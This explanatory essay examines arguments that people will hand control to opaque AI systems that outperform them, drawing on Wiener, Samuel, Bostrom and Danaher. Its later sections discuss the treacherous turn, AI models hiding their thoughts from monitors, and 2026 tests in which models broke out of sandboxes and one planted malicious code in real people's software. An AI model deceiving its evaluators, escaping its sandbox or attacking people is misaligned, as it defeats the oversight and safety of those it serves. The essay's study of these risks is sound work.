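# Arguments that people will voluntarily hand control to better-performing systems they cannot understand

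## What the argument claims

The argument is that people will hand control to artificial intelligence one decision at a time because it decides better or faster than they do, and will keep doing so even though nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. This line of thought goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. It does not require a machine that takes control from people, as most accounts of losing control of AI do. Firms are the usual example, but armies and private individuals face the same temptation. Those who reject the argument expect markets, courts and regulators to keep people in charge.

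In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand control to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports both remarks, neither of which named a target. On 25 November *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) identified the target as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills reported that some employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far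 more capable than any person, and think that in many cases it should. Their favourite comparison is the self-driving car. They argue that once statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but also that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions.

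Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute to him a wish to surrender human free will. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full, he accuses the report of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task. He opposes government by AI outright, however well it would govern. He writes that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He says he has mixed views on AI that completes tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He says automating these tasks will save lives, but he might limit or slow it where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision, or where jobs disappear faster than people can adapt.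 He also expects that people will often prefer to do a thing themselves even if a machine does it better.

Axios stood by the report it had published. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are quite similar. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the Axios framing was uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI, as he does when coding.

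Amodei's distinction is fair as a description of what people intend, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about delegation, which doesn't require anyone to decide to let AI govern. People hand over each task on its own merits. An insurer might let a system settle claims, then set prices, then choose which streets to cover, until a system that nobody can understand strongly influences where people can afford to buy a house, without any legislature having voted for that. The distinction seems hardest to maintain in AI development, Anthropic's own business. The Straits Times pointed out that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he did not say where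 between those two points people should stop.

### The premises

Nobody has a canonical statement of the argument, and its defenders stress different parts of it. Put as generally as possible, it runs:

1. For some kind of decision, a system outperforms the people who would otherwise decide.
2. Nobody, the system's makers included, can follow how it gets from its inputs to its decisions.
3. Checking those decisions costs time or accuracy.
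4. Whoever declines to use the system loses money, safety or comfort.
5. So people delegate the decision to the system.
6. Their formal control over the system then outlasts their effective control.

A system outperforms people when its decisions are better than theirs on average, by whatever measure the people in charge have chosen. In an invented example, an insurer's staff decide whether to pay household claims and get 8 out of every 100 wrong, while a new model gets 5 wrong. The model can still do worse than the staff on a particular sort of claim, and the chosen measure can miss something that customers care about a great deal.

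The model is also opaque, meaning that its users and makers cannot follow how it gets from input to decision well enough to predict or explain what it decides. A model can be opaque without being secret. An engineer at the insurer may be free to print out every number inside the model and still not be able to tell from them why it refused a claim for one burst pipe and paid a claim for another next door.

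Opacity is a large part of what makes checking expensive. Suppose a claims handler reviews all of a model's yes-or-no decisions, and that in every 100 claims both are wrong about the same 2, the model alone is wrong about 3, and she alone is wrong about 6. They disagree on 9 claims, and the model is right about 6 of them. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the error rate rises from 5 in 100 to 8. If she never overrules it, the rate stays at 5 and the insurer has paid her for nothing. The overlap of 2 is arbitrary, since on a yes-or-no decision whichever party errs less overall will be right in most disagreements. To reduce errors, she has to pick out the claims the model got wrong. Doing so perfectly would cut the rate to 2, but for that she would want to know what each decision was based on, and she can't find that out. She may have other clues, such as a phone call with the claimant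 that never reached the file, so checking may still be worth something. The premise is only that it has a cost.

Then a rival insurer buys the same model, settles claims in an hour instead of two weeks, and cuts its premiums. The firm that kept its human claims handlers starts to lose customers, so it hands their decisions to the model too.

Delegation means letting a system make a decision, or adopting its recommendation without an independent judgement. The second case includes rubber-stamping. If an insurer keeps a claims handler to click "approve" on every file, and she does so without examining them, the firm has delegated as fully as if it had dismissed her.

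The insurer retains formal control, the legal or technical right to overrule the system or switch it off. Effective control is having the knowledge, time and freedom to use that right when it matters. The board can vote to withdraw the model at any meeting, but after five years the experienced handlers have left, premiums are based on the model's running costs, and nobody at the company could say which decisions to reverse. Wiener pointed to this gap in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, writing that machines are "theoretically subject to human criticism" but that the criticism may do no good until long after it is relevant.

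Companies still rely on formal controls when they feel uneasy. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's signature on changes they made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The column questions whether a signature is always a meaningful check, since the work arrives faster than people can review it and reviewers tend to trust machines even after a warning. It argues that the person who signs can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

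### Who delegates, and under what pressure

The fourth premise combines pressures that work differently. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it declines to delegate while its rivals do. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described it in a Harvard lecture that appeared in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* as his own view, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people with AI assistance. If human involvement only slows such a business down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to give up control. If this happens across the world economy, people lose their leading place in commerce without anyone having proposed it.

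Saving money would be a reason to hand over control even without competitors. An insurer with a monopoly, for example, would still save its claims handlers' wages. Convenience could be a reason even for someone with no competitors and no budget, who would just rather not do the paperwork.

These pressures differ in what would relieve them. A rule that bound every insurer equally would remove the competitive pressure, since no firm could gain by going first, but each would still want the savings. Heavy damages for wrongful refusals might cancel out those savings. Neither measure would do much about someone who lets an assistant answer his letters because he finds writing them dull.

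The pressure on firms comes mainly from competition and cost. Militaries that decline to hand over control may be defeated, and no regulator can hold both sides to a common rule. Mills reports that Amodei has argued that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, although Anthropic refused to let anyone use its existing models for such weapons. Individuals are mostly drawn by convenience. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати* summarises an October 2026 essay by the columnist Ezra Klein, who gives the example of Meta's assistant Muse. It can connect to a user's email, calendar and bank accounts, then answer messages and make bookings, and its usefulness depends on how much access users give it. Evidence about one of these actors may not help predict what another will do. For example, a bank that moves slowly because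 it is supervised is a poor guide to how an air-defence crew will behave.

### A forecast and a judgement

Predicting that people will delegate is separate from judging that they should not, and someone can hold either view without the other. The Anthropic employees in Mills's account predict delegation and largely welcome it. Ball also thinks the incentives favour delegation, but he objects to it. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he used the lecture to defend continued human primacy under the name "human chauvinism", and proposed incentives and restrictions to preserve it. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, dispute the forecast. They regard total automation as one direction the technology could take, and some of the more extreme attempts at it as unpromising on economic grounds.

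The six premises do not imply that delegation is a mistake. Patients are right to accept general anaesthesia, although nobody fully understands how it works. If the insurer's model makes fewer errors, a handler who always uses her own judgement gets three more claims wrong in each hundred, and some of those claims come from people with a flooded kitchen and no money.

To show that delegation is dangerous, the argument must also assume that the system departs from what people want in a way its record does not reveal, and that they find out only when they can no longer take back control. If the departure shows up early, people repair it as a fault. If they cannot take back control but the system keeps doing what they want, they are dependent on it, which is uncomfortable but not obviously a disaster.

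Suppose the insurer counts a refusal as an error only if the claimant overturns it on appeal. Training on that measure can make the model tend to refuse people who seldom appeal, perhaps the old and the ill. The recorded error rate falls, which the board sees as an improvement, and the model consistently outperforms the staff on the insurer's chosen measure. By the time a journalist discovers the pattern, the handlers who could have rechecked the files are no longer there.

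Another objection to delegation does not depend on the system having a hidden fault. Amodei's case against government by AI rests on people's right to rule themselves, so it would hold even if the AI governed without error.

### The versions and the reply

The four best-known versions of the argument differ on why people would delegate and how it would go wrong. Wiener held that machines act faster than people can understand them, and that people who want to avoid responsibility for a decision are glad to let a machine make it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people will loosen their restraints on a system because its safety record keeps growing, even though a system that behaves well only while it is weak would produce the same record. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people will leave the running of their civilisation to machines because that is easier, and will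 lose the skills they would need to take it back. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) attributes delegation mainly to competition, which rewards the firms and countries that cede decisions to AI and eliminates those that resist.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University disagrees with Hendrycks and the others. It treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, and predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business and that regulation can deal with the cases where the market fails. The essay accepts that keeping a human in the loop, if that means a person must approve every decision before it takes effect, usually ends in rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. The disagreement is over whether audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs can keep people in effective control when nobody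 reviews each decision.

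## Wiener's argument from speed and the wish to avoid responsibility

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He gave his argument about automation in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. Wiener thought it was wrong, and dangerous, to believe that a machine always stays under human control and that people can correct it whenever they like. Many people at the time believed this because they thought nothing could come out of a machine except what someone had put in.

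### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but he worries about how long that will take. If a machine finishes its task in an hour and its owners need a year to work out what it did, their criticism will come too late to change anything. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owners, because it only has to be faster.

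People keep effective control of a machine only if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the damage happens. Wiener's example is a driver who cannot react before his car hits a wall. At 60 miles an hour, for instance, a car covers 88 feet every second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react will hit a wall 100 feet away before he can brake.

The same thing can happen slowly. Wiener describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, and the bottles he can't sell bankrupt him. This is a weaker example than the car, because he could have saved himself by counting his stock every week. But it shows that someone can lose control of a machine he fully understands if he doesn't check what it is doing.

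Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles and the nerves that move them may be healthy, but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, people who have an off switch but don't know when to press it have formal but not effective control of the machine.

Wiener's evidence that machines were already escaping their makers' control was a draughts (checkers) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book by Wiener, explains how such a program learns. The program scores every legal move on factors such as how many pieces each side has, how freely they can move and which squares they command. After a run of games, it reviews the record and changes the weight of each factor so that positions found mostly in winning games score higher. It might begin by weighting command, mobility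 and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4 and end with 10:3:2, without anyone choosing the new ratio or needing to know it.

After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Samuel's draughts program is good evidence that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee, but poor evidence that he can't stop it in time, since nothing much happens in draughts while a player thinks. Samuel had lost some games, and he could have switched the computer off at any point. He also wasn't an expert player, and Wiener reports in the later book that Samuel took some instruction, practised, and went back to beating his program.

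Better evidence came later from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who was also at MIT. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he wrote that the situation Wiener had predicted was "now upon us", but he blamed the size of systems and staff turnover more than speed. Teams of programmers worked on the largest systems for years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time anyone used the result. Nobody then knew how the whole system worked or could state the rules behind its decisions, and any substantial change to those rules was likely to stop it working altogether. His most convincing example is the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked and too many people depended on. He believed the same was true of the Pentagon's war games and of the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, but he gave no details.

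Other cases involve only speed. Weizenbaum mentions a programming error that destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once in September 1971. The journalist Doug Hill, in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), adds the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Investigators later blamed computerised trading. Neither accident required an especially clever machine, and both fit Wiener's argument better than the draughts example does.

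One response to the problem of speed is to automate the safeguards. An exchange, for example, can have another program halt trading when prices fall too fast, so that no person has to react. Wiener accepted that failsafe devices are useful against a danger someone has already recognised, but he thought they did very little against one nobody had thought of. He also wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle for taking over, though by his own argument the handle would help him avoid a tree only if he saw it in time.

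If people can't correct a machine once it has started, they have to give it the right instructions beforehand. Wiener thought a mistake here would be most disastrous in nuclear war, where he considered learning machines quite likely to help decide when to launch. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. Somebody has to define what counts as winning those games. If the rules award points for enemy cities destroyed and deduct too few for cities lost, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country it was supposed to defend. The later book gives a reason to expect bad rules. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so every estimate of the damage is a guess, and generals and missile makers have an interest in guessing low.

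Another of the article's arguments does not depend on speed. People want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help them, and obedient, but Wiener says they cannot have both completely. He imagines a clever Greek philosopher who belongs to a duller Roman and ends up directing his master's actions. This is the closest the article comes to a voluntary handover. The master takes the Greek's advice because it is usually good and because he can't tell when it isn't, so the Greek doesn't have to rebel.

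Wiener offers no historical evidence for this and only asserts that it "must have" happened often. A slave also has wishes of his own and good reason to steer his master towards them, and it isn't obvious that a machine does. But a Roman who could no longer judge his Greek slave's advice would be losing control of his affairs even if the slave wanted nothing for himself.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Anyone who thinks otherwise, according to Samuel, must believe either in magic or that the human will is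 an illusion.

Samuel wrote the program that Wiener used as evidence, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he and Wiener disagreed about less than Samuel's tone suggests.

Samuel's reply does count against Wiener's claim that machines can be original. Samuel had written the procedure by which the program changed its weights, so every later weight followed from that procedure and the games the program had played. Wiener answered in the later book that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. This is true if it means foreseeing the actual moves, but Samuel never said that he could. Someone can know a procedure completely and still lose to a machine that carries it out faster and without mistakes. Both men could have agreed that Samuel knew the rules but could not predict their results, and this unpredictability is what matters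 to anyone who has to rely on the machine.

The reply does not address the argument about time. A machine that does exactly what its programmer specified can still act before he notices that he specified the wrong thing. On the war machine, Samuel's view gives some support to Wiener, who feared that a machine would follow badly chosen rules literally. The magic in the stories Wiener liked to retell is dangerous because it grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

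Samuel had a fairer complaint about Wiener's talk of machines dominating mankind, a prophecy Wiener took from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and his language could easily have given a journalist that impression. Wiener's argument about time doesn't depend on machines being evil or dominating mankind.

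Twenty years later Samuel had not changed his mind. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". He preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had blamed the danger on people's own stupidity and shortcomings. The record up to 1981 mostly supported Samuel. However, as he noted, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, so the record was little guide to what would happen when people used computers to make dangerous decisions.

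If machines have no will, and their faults are the faults of the people who build and use them, then someone is responsible for whatever a machine does. Wiener thought many people would like to escape this responsibility.

### The appeal of a machine nobody can question

*God and Golem, Inc* describes a type of engineer or manager whom Wiener calls the "gadget worshiper". The gadget worshiper is impatient with people because they are unreliable and unpredictable, and he surrounds himself with meek subordinates. He is delighted to discover that a machine can do some of their work, because it is fast, never talks back and expects no consideration.

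Wiener then adds a less obvious motive, "the desire to avoid the personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision". People can shift that responsibility to chance, to superiors whose policies they cannot question, or to a mechanical device that they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. For example, castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and a firing squad gets some blank cartridges mixed in with the live ones. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, said in his defence that he had followed orders. Wiener expected the official who starts the next nuclear war to ease his conscience in the same way.

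Opacity was a drawback for the insurer in the earlier example because it made checking expensive, but it appeals to Wiener's official because he wants to avoid responsibility. If the machine printed out its reasons, he would have to agree or disagree with them, and either way the decision would be partly his. Similarly, the blank cartridges comfort the soldiers only because none of them knows who has one.

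People who want to avoid responsibility may also hand decisions to a machine that isn't any good. The general argument assumes that the system outperforms people, but here it only has to look objective. Castaways draw lots so that nobody has to make the choice, not because lots choose more accurately. Similarly, an insurer might buy a mediocre model because its managers don't want to be the ones who reject a pensioner's claim for a flooded kitchen. This motive should only apply to decisions that are unpleasant or could lead to blame, so it gives nobody a reason to automate a delivery rota.

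A manager who delegates for accuracy would welcome better explanations if they had no drawbacks, whereas one who delegates to avoid blame would probably prefer not to have them.

Wiener gives little evidence for all this. He admits that the motive is "harder to establish in any concrete case", and none of his real-life examples involves a computer. Weizenbaum thought he could already see it in government. He wrote that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while believing that they still made them, and that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" But he named no official and no decision. The motive is plausible, if only because most people have met a clerk who blames the computer. The excuse works only if courts and superiors accept it, and the blame may fall on a junior employee who signed the form, as in Elish's "moral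 crumple zone", rather than on the person who chose the machine.

Wiener had already warned, in a popular book on cybernetics and society in the early 1950s, that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back to them. He also discussed a machine for governing that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined in *Le Monde* in 1948. It would gather data on things like production and markets, work out how people were likely to behave, and so make the state the best-informed player in every contest. Wiener feared that a few people would use this machine to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern in a mechanical way without a machine. He thought both sides in the Cold War had more or less started governing this way. He was not afraid that the machine would take over by itself, because he thought it far too crude.

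In that case the public loses control to the machine's owners, who keep that control. This danger differs from the one in the 1960 article, but the two could easily occur together. A minister who announces that the machine has calculated the right policy is hard to argue with and has an excuse if the policy fails.

### A proof that nobody has read

An imagined case from mathematics is a good test of the argument about time. Suppose an AI system produces a proof of a famous old conjecture, and the proof is 10 million lines long. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need nearly four months to finish, and might still not understand it.

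Yet mathematicians could rely on the result before any of them had read the proof, if the system had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from what came before.

Such a case would not refute Wiener, who wrote only that criticism *may* come too late, but it does show how people could criticise a machine's work effectively long before they understood it. The check could take the place of understanding because the mathematicians would have agreed long ago on exactly what they wanted proved, and the conjecture might take only a few lines to write down. Lean could test every step without any information about how the system had found the proof. The proof could also do no harm in the meantime, since everyone would go on as before if it failed.

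Wiener came close to making this point himself. He wrote that people can always tell whether someone has won a game of draughts, even if they are very unsure how to win. He thought a machine could learn to do anything for which there is a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Such a criterion also lets people accept a result without understanding how the machine reached it.

Even then, a person has to read and understand the statement and the definitions it uses. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the famous conjecture rather than one that merely resembles it. This is the problem of the monkey's paw, which grants a wish as worded, except that here the statement is short enough to check.

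Other checks are only partial. Wiener proposed one for machine translation. One machine translates English into Danish, a separate machine translates the Danish back into English, and a reader compares the result with the original. The reader doesn't need to know Danish or how either machine works. Wiener said that a good translation must pass this test but that passing it is not enough. If both machines make the same mistake in opposite directions, the final English still matches the original. He therefore wanted an expert translator to stay on as a critic. He wanted a doctor to play the same role in diagnosis, and predicted that a diagnostic machine with a fixed policy and no doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

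Some business decisions can be checked almost as well as Lean checks a proof. A dispatcher who gets a delivery route from an opaque system can add up the miles and see whether it is shorter than yesterday's. Most of the important decisions can't be checked this well. A bank that refuses someone a loan never finds out whether he would have repaid it. The insurer can reopen a sample of the claims its model refused, but this takes investigators months, and they may disagree about what the policy was meant to cover. Wiener's own objection was that the rules of economic life change every ten years or so. He compared it to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning.

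The problem is worse in war, because the decision often can't wait for the check. A mathematician can set a doubtful proof aside for a year, but an officer whose system reports an attack may be able to confirm it only by waiting to see whether missiles land.

When people cannot check a system's decision, they have to rely on its past performance. Banks and insurers have a long record to consult, although it leaves out the loans they refused and the claimants who gave up. Wiener pointed out that no such record exists for nuclear war.

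## Bostrom's argument that a good safety record builds trust

Bostrom thinks people could lose control of AI by drawing a sensible conclusion from its past performance. He presented the argument as a story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage.

In the story, AI gradually takes over cars, trains, robots and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the AI misjudged the situation. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others want smarter systems that would make fewer such mistakes. The industry has momentum, so engineers build the smarter systems. Cars then have fewer accidents and military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer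 it is.

A group of researchers then gets promising results with a more general AI that can improve itself. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent.

By this point in Bostrom's story, anyone who still objects faces strong opposition. Alarmists have predicted disasters from robots for years and have been wrong every time. Large industries have money in AI, and many people think national prosperity and military strength depend on it. Eminent scientists have built their careers on AI, and after most of a century of trying, researchers will not stop when they are about to succeed. The new AI has also done as well as it could on its tests. The researchers let it out of the sandbox, and everyone is doomed as a result.

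Some of these pressures have nothing to do with whether the AI is safe. But the warnings that proved wrong, the trend and the test results are evidence that it is, and they would probably also persuade a committee with no money or reputation at stake. Wiener's official wanted a machine to take the blame, so a more conscientious official might have behaved differently, whereas Bostrom's researchers are already careful and look at the data.

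People hand over control voluntarily only until they release the AI, which then takes the rest by force. But people who had learned that smarter means safer would also hand more and more decisions to a system that never used force, as the insurer's board did when the recorded error rate fell.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described a handover driven by competition, without deception. In this scenario, people have copied their minds into computers and can buy any mental function they would rather not perform themselves. They rent programs to do arithmetic, then to handle language, and finally to make their personal decisions. More efficient rivals outcompete those who prefer to do their own thinking. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a prediction. He suggested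 taxing such outsourcing, but thought that only an authority with no outside competitors could maintain the tax without falling behind.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls what happens after the release a treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with people's goals has good reason to cooperate while they can still switch it off or change it. Once it is strong enough to resist them, that reason disappears. An AI that shared people's goals would cooperate both before and after. The two behave alike in the sandbox, and the researchers can't tell which one they have by reading its goals from its code, because the AI is opaque.

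Greater intelligence makes an AI look safer whether it is well-meaning or hostile, because it helps a well-meaning AI avoid accidents and a hostile one avoid showing its hostility too early. Bostrom therefore thinks there is a pivot point beyond which more intelligence makes an AI more dangerous, even though it had always made AI safer before.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival, for example, if it expects its makers to replace it with a system with similar goals. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something valuable and put more trust in the next system.

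In another variant, someone builds an AI to make a project's sponsor happy. At first it pleases him by answering his questions, having a delightful personality and earning him money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happier still. It had nothing to hide before then, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong.

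### What 3,000 safe uses can show

Suppose a power company lets an AI reroute electricity 3,000 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 in 1,000. For *n* uses without a failure, the bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. Another 3,000 safe uses would halve the bound to 1 in 2,000.

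This calculation assumes that the company would notice a failure, that the uses are independent, and that future uses resemble past ones. The last assumption often fails for ordinary reasons. If all 3,000 uses took place in mild weather, they show little about what the AI will do in a blizzard. Engineers can address that by testing the AI in blizzards.

Bostrom also denies that future uses resemble past ones, but his reason is harder to deal with. The use that matters is the first one in which the AI could defeat any attempt to stop it. The record contains no uses of that kind, and when *n* is zero the formula gives no upper bound. The company can't test such a use without taking the risk it wants to measure. It could stage a fake opportunity, but the test works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real.

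A safe record can still be some evidence that an AI is sound if treacherous AIs sometimes slip and give themselves away. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are sound and never fail, and 100 are treacherous. If the treacherous ones never slip either, all 1,000 get through 3,000 uses, and the chance that any one of them is treacherous is still 1 in 10. If a treacherous system slips once in every 1,000 uses on average, only about 5 of the 100 get through, and the chance falls to about 1 in 180. If it slips once in every 100,000 uses, about 97 get through, and the chance is still about 1 in 10. So the value of the record depends on how rarely a treacherous AI would slip, which can't be learned from the record alone.

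### Whether good behaviour is ever evidence

If a hostile AI would behave just like a friendly one, it is hard to see what any AI could do to earn trust. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by Danaher, a lecturer in law, bases an objection to Bostrom on this problem. Sceptical theists are philosophers who defend belief in God against the argument from evil. Their opponents argue that suffering which seems pointless, such as that of a deer caught unseen in a forest fire, probably is pointless, and that a good God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about good and evil to infer that suffering is pointless because it seems so. Danaher thinks Bostrom reasons the same way when he denies that an AI which seems benign probably is benign.

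Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Someone who took it seriously would not know whether to rescue a child he found bleeding in the woods, because the child's suffering might be necessary for some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom: if Bostrom is right, then for all anyone knows, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time. Danaher compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but people rightly ignore his point in daily life.

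Danaher leaves open whether Bostrom is right, but argues that if he is, people should worry even more than Bostrom does and stop developing AI altogether. Danaher also gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. If God made everything, then everything is some evidence of his intentions, whereas people see an AI only in the contrived setting of a test.

The comparison with Hume seems unfair to Bostrom. Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity and gives no reason to expect any particular one to break. Bostrom gives a specific reason to doubt an AI's good record, which is that the AI may be behaving well only because it is being tested. A health inspector who finds a restaurant's kitchen spotless at every announced visit may likewise suspect that it is filthy the rest of the time, and he can check by coming unannounced. Bostrom's suspicion also applies only to an AI that has goals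 that conflict with ours, can recognise a test and can keep up a pretence, and there was never any reason to think Watson met these conditions.

Danaher's objection works better against another of Bostrom's suggestions, that an AI might realise people were monitoring its internal workings and disguise its thoughts. People could not catch such an AI off guard by inspecting it. If they had to assume this of every AI, nothing could count as evidence of safety, and the idea of a treacherous turn would not help them decide which of two systems to trust.

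Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2016 argument that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. If he is right, treacherous systems often fail to hide their values, and 3,000 safe uses are good evidence that a system is not treacherous.

But an AI may not need to tell many lies. An employee who plans to leave in March with the client list can do his job honestly until then, and has only his plan to hide. The AI that wants to please its sponsor has nothing to hide at first. The Alignment Forum page also questions whether human values are so easy to acquire. Many tasks reward a system for being more capable, but relatively few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human. A system could therefore become good at deception before it learned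 to want the right things. Experiments would be needed to find out how often it would slip up.

### Test results in 2026

Developers now have results that resemble the trend in Bostrom's story. Anthropic's Siren test gives a model routine work in one of 26 simulated sandboxes and leaves something tempting, such as a file of passwords, just outside. A model that breaks out only lands in another sandbox. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went rogue 25.8 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so 12.7 per cent of the time, and the newest models did so between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of the time. One heading in the article is "Smarter models may be safer", though Anthropic mainly credits extra training against breaking rules.

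Siren is a staged opportunity of the kind the power company might try, so its results mean less if the model suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases it considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading that reasoning. A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is or acting on the suspicion. Still, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI also found more signs of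 test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about how much these suspicions change what a model does, or whether they make its choices better or worse. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5.2 scored high on a measure of whether a model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

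OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study with more encouraging results, which compared whether models respect warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well only because they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so tests still seem to help in ranking today's models. But none of these models could have overpowered the people using it, so the study can't show how any of them would behave if it could.

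Danaher's argument can be partly answered, because bad behaviour can still count against an AI even where good behaviour counts for little. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

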